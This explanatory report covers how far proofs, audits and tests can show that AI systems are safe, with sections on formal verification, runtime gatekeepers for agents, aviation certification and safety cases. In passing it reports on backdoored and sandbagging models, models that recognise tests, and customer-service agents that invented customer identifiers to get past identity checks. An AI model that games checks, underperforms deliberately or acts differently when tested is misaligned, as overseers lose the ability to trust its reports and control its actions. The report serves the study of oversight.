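Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit that detects such behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of only 22%, it falls to 8%. A clean result is therefore evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for a real model.

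Detection rates from models with planted behaviours may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small part of a model's internal values, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues' models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, and a model that reasoned openly about its plan might be easier to catch. If an attacker has planted a cryptographic backdoor, the detection rate of any feasible search could be practically zero.

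A method that detected the hidden behaviour in all 56 *AuditBench* models could still miss it in similar models. If the 56 models were independent, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 5%. They are not independent, because they share 14 behaviours and one base model, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

Cooney and colleagues think a lie detector that works moderately well can help auditors decide where to look. But claiming with at least 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular aim requires far greater reliability, which they consider well out of reach for current methods. Larger sets of planted models would not fully solve this problem. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers must find some situation in which its real belief shows. Their test sets therefore leave out lies that nobody can detect in any situation, and a detector's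 score does not show how many such lies exist.

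## Safety properties that are hard to write down

A verifier needs an exact specification of the property it checks. Engineers can write one for a steering limit, but nobody has written one for "the assistant never helps cause serious harm". Without that specification, a verifier couldn't prove the property even if it could handle networks of any size.

### From a steering limit to serious harm

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network's steering command, y, always stays between −5 and 5 degrees. The input region is the range of possible sensor readings, and the output condition is −5 ≤ y ≤ 5. The proof has to model only the network and the arithmetic of the computer that runs it, so it has the same form as the proof that y never exceeds 2.5 in the example network.

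The engineer may still have chosen a bad limit. If a car has 2.7 metres between its axles and its front wheels point 5 degrees to one side, it drives in a circle with a radius of about 31 metres. This is a gentle turn at 5 metres per second, but at 30 metres per second it would require a sideways acceleration of about three times gravity, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. To prove that the limit is safe, the engineer also has to model the car's speed and its grip on the road.

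"A pedestrian is always recognised" is harder to formalise because the input region is the set of all images that show a pedestrian, which nobody can define in terms of pixel values. The aircraft taxiing benchmark generates its runway images from four numbers, which avoids a similar problem. A generator for pedestrians would have to cover bodies, clothes, wheelchairs, umbrellas, darkness, rain and the camera's own defects. The engineer must also decide how soon the network has to react and how much of the person has to be visible, since no camera can see somebody standing behind a van. A network that reported a pedestrian in every image would satisfy the property, so the specification must also limit false alarms.

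A perfect description of the inputs and outputs would not be enough to prove the property "the assistant never helps cause serious harm". A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words and get the same answer, but only the burglar uses it to commit a crime, so no condition on the text can separate the two cases. The proof would also need a model of what people do with the answers, and definitions of "serious", "harm" and "helps cause". Those definitions would have to settle, for example, whether an assistant has helped if the user could have found the same facts in a library.

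Developers can instead train a model on principles written in ordinary language, as Anthropic did in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such principles have no exact mathematical meaning. They may conflict with each other, and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Despite these difficulties, some researchers think developers should build AI systems around proofs. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that this is the only way to guarantee human control of AI systems with general abilities at or above human level. They expected AI to do much of the work by writing proofs and helping to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify. As with proof certificates, people would have to trust only the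 program that checks the proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

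The guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of harm without ruling harm out. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide.

| Component | Weakest level | Examples of levels in between | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | No explicit model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect; causal models that human experts have checked | No model needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
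| Safety specification | None | Rules for particular kinds of harm | A full account of everything people regard as harm |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Tests; statistical estimates | A formal proof |

A high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, Tran and colleagues used a strong verifier for their proof about a braking car, but the proof no longer held once they added friction to the world model.

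In *Position*, Singh and Chawla make the related argument that developers should use formal methods to prove safety properties of trained models directly, to guide training, and to explain how models work.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out faults in the design of the landing software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

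Omohundro told another critic, who had raised similar points, that a proof does not make a complex system safe, but a system without one is very likely to have flaws that powerful AI systems will find and exploit. This is compatible with Dickson's objection. It is a good reason to verify software that attackers can reach over a network, where software faults account for much more of the risk than they do on Mars, but it does not provide the original aim, a guarantee about the whole system.

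Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit before a machine is allowed to make it. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

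One response to Dickson was that the proposals concern narrower questions and do not require such a simulation. In Omohundro's example, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper in the machine would block all others. An engineer would then have to prove only that the gatekeeper compares sequences correctly and that nobody can bypass it.

An approved list is practical for DNA machines, but it replaces the property "harmless" with "on the list", so the proof still holds if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake. Researchers would also need approval for every new sequence. Such a list would not work for a chatbot, because most of its answers are new.

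Dickson's third objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro's general reply is that engineers in every field work with simplified models, as chip designers do when they follow rules that make a chip behave predictably. A verifier can also accept a range of starting conditions instead of exact values, as Tran and colleagues' verifier did for the speed of the car ahead. Both replies are convincing for machines that engineers design, but much less so for the people who read a chatbot's answers, because nobody knows which few measurements would be enough to predict what those people will do.

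Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such methods in time. AI has since made proofs much cheaper. According to Inc. Russia, a researcher now at the verification company &Truth built a tool with colleagues that verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar project had taken three specialists five months. But Dickson's doubts were mainly about modelling the world, and cheaper proofs do not provide the models that are missing.

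### Leaving the network unverified

Omohundro agrees that verifying the weights of a large transformer is unlikely to be practical. He proposes instead to verify the gatekeeper, which would sit between the network and the world. For the steering limit, the gatekeeper could be a program that replaces any command above 5 degrees with 5 and any below −5 with −5. The proof that its output stays within the limit takes a few lines and holds for any network, including one with a backdoor. For more complex tasks, the AI system would have to submit each action with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would block any action whose proof failed.

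Developers already use simpler checks on language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as databases and payment systems. The rules typically govern the order of actions. For example, an agent must verify a customer's identity before it opens the account. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce such rules, and considered checking agents while they run to be the most mature approach.

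Agent-C applies safety rules while the model is writing its next tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, the share of GPT-5's behaviour that complied with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in simulated household agents and warned of violations in simulated driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

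But an agent can comply with every rule on individual actions and still fail to do the task safely. In a study of customer-service agents, a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They invented customer identifiers to get past the identity checks, and when the checker blocked one unsafe route they found another. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The finding rests on one study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. Agent-C's better results may come from how it steers the model towards a permitted action, but its 100% compliance applies only to the rules its developers wrote, in tasks with a limited set of actions.

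Engineers can also check some agents before running them. The tool AgentProof examines the chart of steps that an agent is allowed to follow. Among 18 such charts, it found structural faults in 27% and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55%. It can process a chart with 5,000 steps in under a second. The method requires a fixed chart, but most agents in realistic use decide on their next step as they go.

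### Proofs that Claude wrote about other software

AI systems increasingly write software, which can be verified even if the systems themselves cannot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's reason was that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, while formal verification used to take experts years.

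The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned these tests into proofs:

1. Take the outcome that a fuzz test expects and write it as a specification. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Have Claude write a proof that the compiled program meets the specification.
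3. Have Rocq, an established proof-checking program, check the proof.
4. If the program has a bug, have Claude repair the code and prove the property for the new version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points (places where a test passes data to a library) and took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines.

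Years of testing had missed bugs such as one in an image decoder. Triggering it required about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz tests could never have covered more than a negligible share of them.

The proofs apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory, on which each program does one thing at a time. Most computers have a different kind of processor and run a different compiled version of the library. The specification also doesn't require a library to do its job. An image decoder that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it, so someone has to check separately that the code still does its job after Claude's repairs.

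180 million lines of valid proof are not evidence about how Claude itself behaves, such as whether it will refuse to write a computer virus or act honestly when it has access to a company's email. Rocq checks only the proof, so it would accept a valid one from a model with a backdoor. This also makes the method useful with an unverified AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again.

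### Software beneath the proof

A proof about a program usually assumes that the software running the program works correctly. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzz-tested a version of the widely used compression program zlib that developers had verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The tests revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

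Proof checkers can also have bugs. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definitions or by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different answers. A user could use that contradiction to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem in one short step. A developer proposed a fix for the underlying memory fault about 90 minutes after receiving the bug report.

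Testing therefore remains useful after verification. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, as saying that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code by testing it. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but the Lean example supports the same conclusion.

Cryptographic proofs can also cover the computation of a large language model, if the property is narrow enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Its developers tried it on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing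 such proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

FlashProve can handle such a large model because each proof covers a single run, not every input in a region, and because the property it proves, that a given model produced a given reply, can be defined exactly. An outside tester could use it to confirm that customers are getting the same model that passed the tests, though the reply may still be harmful.

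### Translating rules from plain language

Gatekeepers and proofs require exact rules, but people usually state rules in ordinary language. Suppose a company tells its agent to get a customer's agreement before each refund. A translator might produce the formal rule "no refund happens until the customer has agreed". An agent that gets one agreement and then makes three refunds satisfies this formal rule, so a verifier would correctly report no violation, even though the company wanted a separate agreement for each refund.

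A review by Dantas and colleagues found that language models are much better at writing well-formed formulas than at writing ones with the right meaning. Models produced well-formed statements in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language, 96.1% of its translations were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so they would probably score higher. But no study in the review reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks, even with methods that broke requirements into parts or asked the user to clarify them.

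*Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes more recent evidence from Anthropic's tests of methods for finding bugs that break a program's intended rules. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 known bugs. In one set of trials the model had to work out the rule itself, and in the other the researchers supplied it.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
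|---|---|---|
| Writing informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |

Most of the difference came from knowing the rule, at least for the informal proofs. Newer models are also better at inferring rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement comes from memory, because the newer models could recall several of the older bugs. But among nine bugs that no model recalled, the number found still rose from zero to one to five.

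People at software verification companies have noticed the same shift. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs but say that choosing the right specification and assumptions has become the main difficulty. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications too. A person still has to check that the specification matches what was wanted. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

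A model can find many clues in source code about what the programmers intended, and a wrong guess about a file format eventually produces a visible error. To specify "serious harm", a model would have only people's descriptions and judgements to work from. These conflict, and there is no agreed test for which specification is right.

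## What regulators and developers accept as evidence

Regulators and developers must decide whether to release a system even when nobody can specify exactly what it should do. Aviation regulators ask for detailed evidence about each learned component and keep such components out of the most critical functions. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly require developers to test the finished model and report the results.

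### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, explains what it expects in a concept paper on machine learning. The manufacturer first defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the component has to work, and then provides several kinds of evidence:

- accuracy on test data
- tests that cover every requirement
- stable outputs under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating domain
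- results in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the domain, and on inputs that an adversary might choose
- a check that errors on new data stay within the predicted limits.

Tests can supply nearly all of this evidence. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they appear to be limited to "local evaluations". It gives them a larger role after training, when engineers convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer. The manufacturer must show that the conversion has not harmed the network's properties, and EASA expects this to require special techniques such as formal methods. Ordinary tests could miss a rounding error that matters only for rare inputs.

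Aviation engineers give each component a level that reflects the worst effect of its failure, from A for catastrophic to D for minor. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if they have finished learning before they enter service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list for this network consists of design documents, test results and records of the training data, and includes no proof.

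Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It describes a process for developing learned components, from collecting data to installing the network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first version to level C and below, and to networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network.

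The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals only with formal methods. It explains how to choose and apply them to prove robustness properties, such as a limit on how far an output can move when an input changes. It does not set a level of robustness that a network must reach.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The dates in the table come from these sources, EASA's (2026) overview for other regulators, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

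| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Systems that assist people or work with them | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Draft from June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | General requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
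| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Learned components up to level C | Still a draft in October 2026; publication planned for 31 December |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing robustness | Voluntary standard since 2023 |

### The Collins study of equipment life

In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how formal methods could help manufacturers meet these expectations. They studied a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings from sensor measurements. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance. EASA and Collins used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods to check the network's behaviour.

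Collins also supplied three networks of this kind to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe three types of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: roughly, the estimate responds in the expected direction when measurements shift steadily by 5% to 20%.
- If-then rules: the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

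The robustness and monotonicity properties each apply around one example, but a manufacturer wants them to hold throughout the operating domain. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each general property with many local ones, each centred on a point in the test data. They used abstract interpretation to prove properties and simulations to search for counterexamples.

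Evidence from local proofs is partly statistical. If a verifier proved a property around each of 1,000 randomly chosen points, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.3%, with 95% confidence, on the share of similar points around which the property fails, but such points could still exist. Kirov and colleagues did not assess how accurate this generalisation from local properties is, leaving that for future work.

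EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its main objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. These methods have already found important faults. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

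### Testing duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate or require a proof.

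A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, model organisms, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Developers who sign the code agree to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming, and in most cases to let outside evaluators test the model. The code mentions quantitative safety guarantees only as an example of a possible safety measure.

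The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that these rules will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate.

Developers' own safety assessments rely on similar evidence. Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 draws on tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, transcript reviews, and monitoring during training. The tests are a less reliable guide to real use because the model can recognise when it is being tested.

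None of this evidence is a formal guarantee about the model, because nobody has the specification or the verifier that such a guarantee would require. Anthropic's proofs are about open-source libraries and FlashProve's are about the origin of replies, so neither provides such a guarantee.

There is some demand for stronger evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security by importance, and placed formal verification of security properties ninth. The proposal is to prove that particular dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission, are impossible. This is much narrower than proving that a model is safe. One co-author co-founded a company that could benefit from this work.

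### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A single case can combine proofs, tests, expert judgement and operating records.

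Paul, Prince and colleagues built an argument of this type for a runway-alignment system, in a report for the FAA. They used a scheme called Overarching Properties, which requires showing that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets the specification, and that nothing else the system does could cause unacceptable harm. A proof about a network mostly helps to show that the system meets its specification.

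Traditional safety cases assume that engineers specify a system before building it and that it stays the same after approval. Lee and colleagues explain that general-purpose models fit these assumptions poorly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may update the model without telling the companies that use it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to check the model's outputs against, so they compare the model with a person or an older system whose safety nobody has established either.

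### A worked example

A safety case is easier to build for a small component with a narrow task. Suppose an airline uses a network with four inputs, including vibration, to estimate how many hours a bearing will last. Mechanics replace the bearing when the estimate falls below 200 hours. The airline wants to show that at least 99.6% of bearings that are about to fail get a warning.

| Claim | Evidence |
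|---|---|
| If measured vibration is above 8 mm/s, the estimate is below 200 hours | A proof for all permitted values of the other three inputs, with a margin for rounding |
| At most 0.3% of bearings fail without first vibrating at more than 8 mm/s | 1,000 independent records of failures, with no exceptions |
| The sensor misses such vibration in at most 0.1% of failing bearings | 3,000 independent checks on badly worn bearings, with no misses |
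| Bearings and sensors in service still behave as they did in the tests | Monitoring, including inspections of worn bearings |

The proof rules out the network receiving a high reading and still giving a long estimate, so a bearing can fail without a warning only if it does not vibrate enough or the sensor misses the vibration. Adding the limits on these two problems gives at most 0.4%, even if the problems tend to occur together. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the airline can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

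The proof applies only while all four readings stay within the ranges it covers, and the software can check this each time it runs. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest using verified regions as guards in this way. If a reading fell outside the ranges, the software would refer the bearing to a mechanic.

Combining the evidence this way assumes that future bearings and sensors will resemble those in the tests. Suppose the airline starts flying to desert airports, where dust makes some bearings crack without vibrating. The proof is still correct, but the 0.3% limit no longer applies. If 5% of failing bearings now gave no warning, inspectors would have to examine about 60 failing bearings for a 95% chance of finding at least one that gave no warning. That delay in discovering the problem may be acceptable for a bearing with a backup, but not for a part whose failure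 could destroy the aircraft.

### Whether to require proofs

If regulators always required proofs, they could keep out systems that would prevent injuries. Nobody can define every image of a pedestrian, so a regulator who demanded proof that cars always recognise pedestrians could not have approved Waymo's fleet. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars over the same 271.3 million miles. Certification can also cause delays when no proof is required. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, warn that separate European and American procedures could make some useful systems too expensive to introduce.

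Developers might also choose properties because they are easy to prove. In the bearing example, a network that always estimated zero hours would satisfy the proved claim, but mechanics who followed its estimates would replace every bearing immediately. A developer who needed a robustness certificate for an image classifier might accept much lower accuracy on ordinary pictures to get one.

One argument against relying on tests alone is that they cannot support claims of very low failure rates. The same argument motivates the proposals for guaranteed safe AI. Guidance for large aircraft allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could demonstrate that rate by flying for one year without a major failure. To demonstrate the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, the same fleet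 would need to fly for 10,000 years without a catastrophic failure.

Regulators currently allow neural networks no higher than level C, the level for major failures. This limit roughly matches what testing can show, although EASA attributes it to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. Cofer, who works for Collins, argues that a simple network with a few well-defined numerical inputs might qualify even for level A if its developers ruled out unintended behaviour through formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense tests. He does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet this standard yet.

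Some methods for simple networks are still new. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a technique from Collins that proves a limit on a network's error on unseen inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that formal methods have given strong guarantees for selected properties, but nobody has used them to show that a network follows the intended policy at every point of a complete input grid.

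The case for requiring a proof is strongest for a component that must almost never fail, has few inputs and has a property that engineers can state exactly. A general-purpose model meets at most the first condition. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Under that standard, a company that cannot get strong enough evidence about a model can rely on it less, for example by having a person or a verified gatekeeper check each action.
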